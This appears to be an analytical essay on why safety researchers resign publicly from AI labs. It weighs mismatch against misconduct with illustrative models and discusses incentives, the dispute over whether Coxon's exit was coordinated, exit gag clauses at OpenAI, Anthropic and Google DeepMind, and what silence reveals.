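Safety teams recruit people who already worry about AI, so even a careful lab will lose some of them. Sharma wrote in his letter that he came to San Francisco after his PhD "wanting to contribute to AI safety". Hitzig had believed she could help AI's builders get ahead of the problems it would create. These are individual accounts, and people who leave explain why they joined more often than others do. Still, safety teams are probably more worried than the rest of the staff.

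Suppose, using invented figures, that half of a careful lab's safety researchers were seriously worried about AI when they joined, compared with one in twenty of its other staff. Suppose also that each year a seriously worried employee has a 4% chance of resigning with a public warning, and anyone else has a 0.2% chance. About 2.1% of the safety researchers would then leave this way each year, compared with about 0.4% of the other staff. Safety researchers would resign in protest more than five times as often as their colleagues, though the lab had done nothing wrong. Reports that safety staff keep quitting are therefore weak evidence of misconduct unless they include a comparison with safety staff elsewhere.

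Comparing resignation rates between labs creates a different problem. Suppose a second lab is careless, which doubles both chances. It has never advertised itself as safety-minded, and only a tenth of its safety researchers were seriously worried when they joined. About 1.2% of them will leave with a public warning each year. That is little more than half the careful lab's rate, because the careless lab hired fewer researchers who were seriously worried to begin with.

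| Lab | Safety staff seriously worried when hired | Yearly chance of a public exit, worried / not worried | Public exits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, recruits on safety | 50% | 4% / 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Careless, does not | 10% | 8% / 0.4% | 1.2% |

OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to those in Google's Pentagon contract, according to Fortune (2026), while Anthropic refused. A lab that had never promised to stay out of weapons would have disappointed fewer of its staff by signing. Fewer protests at such a lab would not show that its contract was better, and a lab with high stated ideals should not be judged more harshly merely because its staff took them seriously.

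Comparing a lab with its own past partly avoids the problem that labs recruit different kinds of people, because one lab's recruits are more alike from year to year. If exits from the same safety team double in a year when its hiring and size have barely changed, the kind of people who join can't explain the increase.

### What mismatch and misconduct each predict

If people leave because the company has changed and they have not, their resignations should follow announced changes of business, which is when staff learn that their jobs have changed. Those who leave should be on fairly good terms with the company, since they think it has chosen a different path and has not wronged anyone. They should also tend to take similar work elsewhere, because they still want to do what they were hired to do.

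Misconduct should produce a different pattern of resignations. Staff discover hidden wrongdoing at irregular times, so some should resign when the public knows of nothing that would prompt them to. Their allegations should include facts that the lab has not disclosed, with names, dates or documents, and some of them are likely to have complained first to a board, a lawyer or a regulator. People with no attachment to the old mission should leave too, because a lawyer or an accountant who finds a false statement also has a reason to resign.

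These differences are useful but far from decisive. Friendly farewells are the least reliable, because a lab can buy them. Until May 2024, a departing OpenAI employee who criticised the company risked losing vested equity, so a courteous goodbye from that period reveals little. The next job does not separate the two explanations well either, since a researcher who had seen misconduct would also want to do the same work somewhere more honest. Saunders's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits both explanations.

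The timing of resignations is more informative, but an announcement can itself expose a lie. If managers privately tell staff that the company will never sign a certain contract and it then signs, staff will resign after a public event even though their complaint is about deception.

When an announced change explains a resignation, the resignation adds little to what the announcement already revealed. Anyone who read OpenAI's plan in January 2026 knew that ChatGPT would carry ads. Those readers could learn something new from Hitzig's resignation a few weeks later only if she knew more than the plan disclosed or had better judgement about it than they did.

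### Four exits

The group that left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic seems to be a good example of mismatch, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab, set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and started selling access to its models in 2020. At Anthropic, the group continued the same kind of research. Global News writes that they pledged a more "safety-centric" approach than their competitors, while Scripps News reports that they "cited governance concerns". Those concerns could be anything from an unwise company structure to a board that was not told the truth. Both accounts are journalists' summaries from about five years later, so they can't rule out a more serious complaint.

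Hitzig's resignation is the clearest example of a company changing while the employee did not. She had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She left less than four weeks after the advertising announcement, and Global News quotes her as writing that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". She continued to pursue similar questions after leaving. An event listing from Harvard's engineering school describes her as a junior fellow at the university and quotes her view that the real question is "not ads or no ads" but how to avoid excluding people from AI tools.

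One sentence in her essay, however, comes close to alleging misconduct. She wrote that OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement. The principles OpenAI published in January included a commitment not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, so if she is right, the company has broken that commitment. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones would not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

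In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported early results showing no effect on the company's measures of consumer trust, and announced that the trial would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The company took these measurements itself, within weeks of the trial's start, and they don't test a fear about what commercial pressure will do over several years.

Sharma's letter is a less clear case of mismatch. He praised his colleagues' kindness and "willingness to make difficult decisions", and he named no change in Anthropic's business as his reason for leaving. He also didn't look for the same work elsewhere. Besides the poetry degree, he planned to write, coach and work with groups. He wanted to contribute in a way that let him bring "more of my particularities". He seems to have changed at least as much as the company did.

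In the part of his letter about Anthropic, Sharma wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, so this is a weak accusation against one company. One of the two documents he could not share was titled *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*, so he presumably thought Anthropic's internal accountability needed strengthening. He also listed his work on internal transparency mechanisms among his proudest achievements, which suggests that Anthropic let him build some.

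Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* compared the two exits and preferred Hitzig's, because she warned of something real and imminent while Sharma described a vague crisis. Hitzig's complaint is easier to assess, but most of what she described was a lawful policy OpenAI had announced.

Turner spent months trying to change Google's plans before he left. He began in January 2026, after learning that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had shot and killed two people that month. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, he shifted his efforts to stopping a military contract. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, within a day or two. Turner also got Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic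 in its court fight with the Pentagon.

Turner's counter-proposal would have let Google sell to the military on conditions. A seven-seat review body appointed by the chief scientist would advise on contracts, with two seats for the cloud division, which wanted the sales. The body could delay a deal for up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to AI staff would have to disclose that they had. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, whose junior colleagues seemed keen but warned that an answer would take months. The press reported the signed deal on 27 April, and Turner left on 9 June.

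Most of this evidence supports a mismatch between Turner and the company. He left about six weeks after a known change and now describes himself as an independent alignment researcher. He doesn't favor a rival lab either. In an interview published as NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he said that Anthropic should slow down too. He spent two months on a petition and contract terms, which shows that he thought the decision was wrong and reversible, but an employee might work just as hard against a lawful contract as against an improper one. Only his claims about broken promises take the case beyond mismatch.

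Two other people resigned over Google's military work, and neither was a safety researcher. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, told colleagues that his decision to leave had become "unavoidable" after Google let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. His exit can't be explained by the kind of person who joins a safety team, so it is somewhat better evidence that the contract itself was the cause.

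Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* when she left in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023, thinking of it as a "dream company" for research, and worked on routing power through electricity grids. The day after the Pentagon deal became known, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. But her doubts had begun with Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI tools to Israel's military. The Intercept had reported on Nimbus a year before she joined, which suggests that an employee can feel a company has changed when they have only learned more about it.

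### When the old mission was a promise

A mismatch between employee and company is not an innocent explanation for a resignation if the company used a promise to recruit people and then broke it. Turner (2026) argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google DeepMind did this. He cites several commitments, some of which support the charge better than others.

| Commitment | Made to | Did the 2026 Pentagon deal break it? |
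|---|---|---|
| 2014 condition of sale: no military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | DeepMind's founders | Yes, on the wording Hassabis has given, unless the founders had released Google from it |
| 2018 pledge not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons | The public | Depends on what counts as support |
| 2018 AI principles ruling out weapons and some surveillance | The public | No, because Google had removed these prohibitions in February 2025 |
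| Managers' assurances in March 2026 that Google would not accept "all lawful use" | DeepMind staff | The deal contradicted them, but they were deceptive only if the managers knew better |

*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on Turner's essay, treats the deal as exactly what Hassabis had ruled out as a condition of selling DeepMind. DeepMind employees could reasonably have relied on that condition when they took their jobs, but they could not have enforced it. It was an agreement between the buyer and the sellers, who could have changed it between themselves, and the public knows its wording through Hassabis.

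The 2018 pledge is stronger ground for a charge of misconduct. Google DeepMind signed it as an organisation, and so did Hassabis and Dean. Removing prohibitions from Google's AI principles did not withdraw a separate pledge. Turner says its signatories should explain how staying is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or leave. (Dean did leave Google that summer, though he has not publicly given the Pentagon deal as his reason.)

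Whether the deal broke the pledge depends on what "support" means. In Google's defence, the contract describes the system as not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Free Press Journal. In May a Google spokesperson repeated that AI should not control weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner himself credits Google with an ethics review that apparently led it to stop bidding for a drone contract. A general-purpose model can also draft emails and summarise reports, and selling one to an army is not the same as building a weapon.

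Turner answers that the wording on intentions binds nobody and that the contract gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. He argues that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons, so a company that hands over its model and can't see how the Pentagon uses it has a "blindfold", which "does not absolve responsibility". Google may not be supporting any such weapon, but it has given up the means of finding out, which few people who read the pledge in 2018 would have expected. Turner's wording, that the pledge "appears broken", is about right.

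OpenAI's change of direction is harder to describe as a broken promise because its mission is so broad. OpenAI can claim to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity whether it is a nonprofit lab or a company selling ads in a chatbot, and it makes that claim explicitly in its advertising principles. In 2024 Altman called ads a "last resort", which expressed reluctance but did not rule them out. Employees can read their own hopes into a mission like this and feel betrayed when the company interprets it differently. Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has kept a narrow promise, such as the one about weapons.

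A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it still harms the people who relied on it. A researcher may have turned down other jobs because of the promise, and the company keeps the benefit of their work. Withdrawing the promise is misconduct only if managers already planned to drop it when they hired the researcher. But even without misconduct, the withdrawal should make outsiders less confident in the lab's other commitments, and it is a fair reason to resign.

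A change of business can also create a legal problem, even if the company made no promise. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, saying that it had broken copyright law by training models on material from the web. Fortune (2024) links his charge to OpenAI's shift from research to making money, since Balaji recalled a belief that a research project could generally train on any data. If he was right, the shift from research lab to company selling ChatGPT made an acceptable practice unlawful and also put him at odds with OpenAI. Anthropic faced a copyright claim too, and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors who alleged that it had trained its models on pirated copies of their books.

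## What a public exit can earn

A researcher who leaves over a broken promise or a change in the lab's business can keep the reason private. Those who speak up may lose money and friends, but they may also gain attention, work and influence, and critics often suspect that they spoke up for these gains. An outsider therefore needs to know how large the gains are and whether the researcher could have expected them.

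### The rewards so far

Coxon received by far the most attention. He posted his thread at 8:04 p.m. Eastern time on 8 September 2026, from an account with almost no history. It had more than 123 million views within a day, according to amuseonx, a political newsletter that opposes the regulation Coxon wants. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it the next morning, followed 42 minutes later by Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois. By late September the thread had passed 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

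Researchers who quit publicly also gain standing among people who worry about AI, some of whom openly call for such exits. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wants lab staff to object loudly, "sometimes even quitting and speaking up in public". Coxon won some respect outside that circle too. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

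After Coxon's public exit, the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify on 5 October, and the council also expected Turner and Kokotajlo, Cattan and Nahmias (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI*. Coxon told the hearing that AI companies were extremely reckless and that nobody knew how to stop models from developing goals of their own, according to news.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026).

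Some researchers who resign find funding for new organisations. Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. By amuseonx's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $505,000 for the project in 2024 and more than $2 million in 2025. These sums exceed the $1.7 million of equity Kokotajlo had put at risk, but grants pay for an organisation's staff and costs. Kokotajlo personally gets only a salary, which he would also have had at OpenAI.

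Coxon told AFP in November that his next job would probably be at a nonprofit too (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). The reporter also noticed that the media storm had taken a toll on him and that he occasionally stared into space.

Few researchers who resign publicly gain nearly this much. Chughtai and O'Callahan quit Google DeepMind in the same month as Coxon and gave similar warnings, but neither became famous. A researcher planning a public exit could reasonably expect a few news stories, some new friends and perhaps a job at a nonprofit.

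### What a quiet leaver can earn

Coxon had already left one lab quietly, which allows a comparison. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, and Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he believed Anthropic was more transparent about safety. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion that month, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. When it went public in November, it ended its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reported that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested that month.

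A start-up can pay even more, though with less certainty. A one-in-ten chance of $20 million in shares is worth $2 million on average, more than Kokotajlo's stake in OpenAI.

Researchers don't need a public exit to get a job at a safety nonprofit either. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and later wrote on X that humanity might not survive the race. METR has announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos, so it can afford to hire researchers without a public profile. If a researcher could have had the same job after a quiet exit, the job isn't a reward for speaking out.

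### How a reward lowers the bar

In the earlier model, a researcher leaves publicly if their credence q is above (L − R)/V, where L − R is the net loss and V is the value they put on getting out and warning others. That formula compares a public exit with staying, but a researcher with an offer from a rival lab must also compare a public exit with leaving quietly.

Let Q be the value of the best quiet job. Staying is worth 0, a quiet exit is worth Q − L, and a public exit is worth q × V + R − L. The public exit beats the quiet one if

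q > (Q − R)/V

The researcher speaks out only if q is above both thresholds. The table uses L = 1.7 and V = 3 as before, with a rival's offer worth Q = 2, all in millions of dollars.

| Expected reward for speaking (R) | Credence needed to prefer speaking to staying | Credence needed to prefer speaking to the rival's offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

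Critics of researchers who resign publicly are right that a larger reward for speaking out makes less worried people willing to do it. Someone who expects $1.4 million worth of fame and future work needs only a third of the credence in their concerns as someone who expects $0.2 million, if both have the same offer from a rival. But critics rarely mention that the more a researcher could get by leaving quietly, the more worried they must be to speak out. For a pretraining researcher in 2026, leaving quietly was probably worth much more than anything a nonprofit could pay.

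The calculation treats the rival as no safer than the lab the researcher is leaving. If the researcher thinks the rival is more careful, moving there also eases their conscience, so they need to be even more worried to give up that option and speak out.

### Rewards the leaver didn't see coming

R and L are the reward and loss a leaver expected when deciding. Suppose a researcher would value Coxon's level of fame at $5 million but thinks the chance of getting it is one in a hundred. That prospect adds $0.05 million to R and lowers the threshold by less than two percentage points. If the researcher were certain of the fame, it would outweigh both the lost equity and the rival's offer, and they would leave even if they weren't worried at all. An outsider who judges a leaver's motives by how famous they became assumes the leaver knew the fame would come.

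Coxon says he was "very surprised by everything". He has an obvious reason to say so, but the claim is plausible, since researchers had issued dire warnings for years without such a response. He clearly foresaw some attention, because the Wall Street Journal had a story about his resignation ready. Kokotajlo had less reason to expect a reward in 2024, when few people had resigned from a lab over safety and spoken publicly about it. His project's grants came later.

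The same rule applies to sacrifices made after an exit. At Stanford in November, Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but admitted he liked money. People on social media mocked him, and a few days later he promised to give everything the shares earned to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name. The pledge may prove very generous, but it isn't evidence of what he believed in September.

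People who resign after Coxon know how much attention an exit can attract, so they may expect more attention than he did. But their story will probably be less new to journalists than his was.

### Was Coxon's resignation coordinated?

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, questioned Coxon's resignation on the All-In podcast, drawing on a timeline of the first reposts compiled by Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center. The best version of their case is that an existing network of advocates with shared funders spread Coxon's message to the public, and journalists then treated a forecast as a disclosure. That wouldn't require a secret plot. Sacks also suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to quit, which would be a much more serious charge.

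Townhall (2026) reported that Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. In late September, the news site Pirate Wires added a claim about a communications firm. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) emphasized that claim. The table separates what these outlets reported from what critics concluded.

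| Subject | What the outlets reported | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story | The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive at 7:46 p.m., 18 minutes before the thread (amuseonx) | Others arranged the launch |
| Early reposts | Staff of Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project reposted within 15 minutes; a program officer at Coefficient Giving, another Moskovitz organisation, was 14th (Townhall) | Funded advocates ran a campaign |
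| Scholarship | $20,000 from a Good Ventures programme in 2022 (Townhall) | He was a plant |
| Communications firm | An email and two unnamed sources indicate that the firm DEY. Ideas + Influence was trying to book him for an interview on 9 September (Asianet Newsable, RedState) | His campaign was professional from the start |

The newspaper story shows that Coxon planned his announcement, as most people who resign publicly do. Hitzig, for example, resigned in a New York Times essay, which the paper's editors must have accepted beforehand. A researcher acting alone would need to speak to a reporter in advance just as much as one with backers, so the early story is almost no evidence either way about whether Coxon had backers.

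The first three people to repost Coxon's message were professional advocates, who probably didn't all happen to be watching a dormant account that evening. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and from people in AI safety, which might explain why the three were ready. Mint reports that he met one of them, Kokotajlo, before leaving, and that Kokotajlo told him quitting was right. Sacks therefore has good grounds for saying that an existing network helped to spread the message. But that network could hardly have produced 170 million views unless many strangers also wanted to read it.

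Critics also point to who funds the advocates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025, in addition to its grants to the AI Futures Project. Tallinn, whose money is associated with the fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The same wealthy people therefore own part of Anthropic and fund groups that want it regulated. Moskovitz replied that his foundation held all his Anthropic shares and that he did not benefit from them personally. METR, which critics include in the same network, says it takes no money from AI labs, although the labs let it use their models for free. Protos reported both replies but had not checked the accusations.

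These links reduce the weight the early endorsements deserve. Advocates who share funders and friends are likely to agree with each other, so an outsider should count their three reposts as little more than one. The links don't show that anyone directed Coxon, and amuseonx concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. A funder who fears AI will naturally support groups that fear it too, and those groups will naturally repost a warning they agree with.

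The scholarship is weaker evidence. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school, so it's unsurprising that he applied for money from people with similar interests. He would have had the scholarship whether he joined Anthropic sincerely or as a plant. Anyone who thinks he was a plant also has to explain why he had spent three years making models more capable, and why he had ignored a friend who urged him to stop. Former colleagues didn't think of him as especially vocal about safety. Someone who changed his mind would behave like this, though a very patient plant might too.

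### What Coxon denied

Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon on 9 September whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing and "coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He did say he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but, according to RedState, he presented this as coming afterwards.

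Coxon's answer to Baier was too sweeping. By his own account, he had taken advice from people in AI safety and asked others to spread his post. He may have thought Baier was asking about paid backers, but viewers would have understood him to mean that he had no help.

The Washington Post denial is harder to refute. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, pointed out that it does not rule out help from individuals, or help from organisations after the post went up. The email from DEY. is consistent with the denial, since RedState dates it to the day after the thread. RedState also says the firm had booked interviews in advance for another of its contacts, the AI safety advocate Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's publicity. If so, the firm probably knew the publicity was coming, though someone other than Coxon may have told it. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate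 Wires' questions. Asianet Newsable noted that the investigation did not show that he had invented his warnings.

Critics also dispute how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that it was four months, which fits Mint's report that he joined in May. Jordan Schachtel, a critic whose post Townhall quoted, claimed to have proof that it was fewer than two months, based partly on a photograph of Coxon at a machine-learning conference on 8 July. If Schachtel is right, Coxon misled Axios, and his first shares would not have vested until early 2027, at least four months after he gave them up rather than two. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date. Neither figure changes the three years of experience at leading labs that he relied on in his thread.

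RedState also wrote that Coxon had no financial stake in Anthropic because none of his equity had vested, but he could have had one by waiting.

### New allies and later statements

A leaver who joins a network of critics is likely to say more over time, perhaps for good reasons. Former staff of different labs can compare notes, and current staff may confide in someone who has already spoken out. But a leaver also acquires friends, an audience and possibly an employer who all prefer one version of events. If they took back a warning, they would lose much of what they had gained, so it means little that they haven't.

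Coxon's statements have become more demanding. In September he told WIRED that Anthropic was not cutting corners: "No, not yet." In October he told New York's councillors that some kind of slowdown might be necessary. In November he told protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters that the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. He accused it of planning to start as early as 2027.

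Asking what former employees have learned since leaving can help distinguish new information from new loyalty. A changed account is more credible if the former employee can name a document, event or conversation that came after the earlier account. Coxon's claim about Anthropic's plans for 2027 would be stronger if he said whether he learned of them as an employee, from a former colleague or from the company's public statements. The same question applies to Zarkesh, who also changed views of Anthropic after leaving.

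It also helps to compare the leaver's accounts of the past over time. New information can change someone's opinion of what they saw, but it shouldn't change their description of it. If Coxon began to say that he had watched Anthropic skip safety checks in the summer of 2026, he would be contradicting his first interviews, and an outsider should suspect his new company's influence. He doesn't appear to have done this. The change has mostly been in his view of what Anthropic should do.

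Researchers who resign are also more credible when they disagree with their allies on some points. Coxon says chatbots are useful and people should keep using them. He also says he isn't a whistleblower because he revealed no secrets, though the label would probably help him. These are small signs of independence, but someone repeating a campaign's lines would have less reason to say such things.

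### When a motive should count

When a researcher gains from making a claim about a former lab, that is a good reason to discount some claims but not others. Suppose a researcher who resigned says that the lab cut short a safety test, and an outsider had thought this 20% likely. If researchers with nothing to gain would make the claim 50% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and the probability would rise to 71%. A researcher who expected fame might make the claim 80% of the time when it was true and 40% of the time when it was false. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and the probability would rise only to 33%.

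A departing researcher's motive makes their word weaker evidence, but it doesn't make their claim less likely than it was before they spoke. If they publish the test records and others confirm they are genuine, the motive hardly matters, because the records would look the same whoever released them.

Coxon's statements therefore need to be judged separately. Outsiders can check his claim about his colleagues, that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger publicly endorsed the warning 83 minutes after the thread appeared, while still working for Anthropic. Coxon's account of his own publicity depends on his word, which his answer to Baier has made less reliable. His statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves extra weight, because a critic looking for attention would have gained more by saying the opposite. His forecast that AI could be highly dangerous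 by the end of 2027 rests on arguments that anyone can examine, so his motives have little bearing on whether it is right.

Rewards can also make testimony more reliable if they depend on whether it is true. Cattan and Nahmias describe a proposal before the New York City Council to give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of any fines recovered. A false accuser would be unlikely to collect, but could become famous before anyone checked the accusation. Coxon would have earned nothing under this proposal, because he didn't report a violation.

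Opponents of the researchers who resign also gain from the positions they take. Huang sells chips to the companies that Coxon wants to slow down. Sacks works for a president who has rejected warnings of an AI catastrophe. Sacks argues that licensing rules would protect the largest labs from smaller rivals and open-source projects. That is a good reason to examine the rules, but it isn't evidence of whether a lab behaved well.

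Company spokespeople are paid to defend their employers, and many probably own shares in them. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in November, so it had a strong reason that autumn to reassure investors about its safety work. An outsider who halves the weight of a departing researcher's unsupported claims because the researcher might become famous should discount a spokesperson's unsupported claims at least as much. This applies to Google's claim that it was receptive to Turner's proposal.

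## Leavers who say nothing

Critics examine the motives of researchers who resign publicly. Most people who leave an AI lab presumably avoid this scrutiny, because they give no reason or only thank their colleagues. A count of public resignations leaves them out, so an outsider who relies on that count needs some idea of how many others left and why they kept quiet.

### From an exit to a headline

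Some researchers who leave without comment have nothing to report. Others have a concern but dislike publicity, want to keep their friends at the lab, or doubt that a public dispute would achieve anything.

Contracts silence some people who would otherwise speak. A confidentiality agreement bars a former employee from revealing private information, such as the two documents Sharma mentioned in his footnote. A non-disparagement agreement also bars criticism based on public facts. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

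People also fear for their careers. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Around the start of October it dismissed three more safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. None of the four resigned, so their cases are not exits in the sense used here, and outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Even so, the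 risk of losing a job on disputed grounds is enough to make most people careful about speaking.

Journalists then choose among the people who do speak, favouring famous names and large sums. When Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind was losing talent to rivals, its examples included David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo and whose new start-up was worth $5.1 billion. But fame isn't the only thing that matters, since hardly anyone had heard of Coxon before his thread.

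Suppose, with invented figures, that three labs each lose 40 researchers in a year.

| Lab | Researchers who left | Left over safety | Said so publicly | Made the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, strict exit contracts | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Well known, no such contracts | 40 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Little known, no such contracts | 40 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

The lab with strict contracts lost two and a half times as many people over safety as the well-known lab without them, but had only a third as many public exits. Staff at the well-known lab and the little-known one behaved identically, yet someone who counted news stories would think the well-known lab was six times worse. A reader who saw only those six stories might also suppose that researchers generally leave the well-known lab over safety, although four in five left for other reasons.

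### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI had a strict exit agreement. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who obtained it, described its terms in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. They could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms.

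Altman apologized when he promised to leave vested equity alone, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He said that OpenAI had never carried out the threat and that the threat should never have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. Chief executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he lied, but it does make his ignorance harder to excuse.

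His statement that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because a company that frightens nearly everyone into signing rarely has to carry out its threat.

On 23 May OpenAI repeated the promise about vested equity to former employees, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement terms. The exceptions seem to have been people with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior staff were probably the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they tend to know the most about how the lab behaves.

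### Similar clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not mention to anyone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had concluded that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. That was two weeks after Vox exposed OpenAI's agreements and some weeks before Habryka's post, although Anthropic seems to have announced the change only when he raised the matter.

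McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka replied that this was a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had plainly banned any mention of the clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement and said its wording on secrecy had been explicit. McCandlish later said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered confidential agreements of this kind, only that everyone could now talk about having signed one. He said Anthropic would still honour its obligations under mutual agreements.

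McCandlish's "unclear" was therefore wrong about at least one agreement. As with Altman, whether he deceived anyone depends on whether he knew the wording.

Anthropic treated its leavers much better than OpenAI did. It paid Nanda cash for his signature, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away something people had already earned. But in both cases outsiders heard nothing and didn't know why. A signature also doesn't necessarily mean that the person is hiding something. Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered declining the money, which suggests he had no particular secret to keep. Anthropic released him when he asked.

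Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts with a lifetime ban on criticizing the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who quit in October 2026 over Google's military work, published the clause he had signed in 2024 and said that it "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori, who resigned over the same issue, told the BBC about her own clause on the same day, and current staff in Britain then found it in their contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also dropped the lifetime part from contracts for new staff. Employees want existing contracts amended too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, but Google has not said whether it will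 do this.

Kirsch says he objected to the clause in a formal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. The promise not to enforce it came nine days after he and Liguori went public.

### When silence is bad news

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom worked out when a listener should take silence as bad news. One of his examples is a salesman who can leave out facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer knows the salesman would mention anything favourable and so assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

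Suppose five labs have safety audit scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each lab can publish its score for free, and none can fake it. If nobody published, outsiders would assume that every lab had the average score of 60, so the labs with 80 and 100 publish. The remaining three average 40, so the lab with 60 publishes. The last two average 30, so the lab with 40 publishes. The lab with 20 has nothing to gain by publishing, but everyone can now work out its score.

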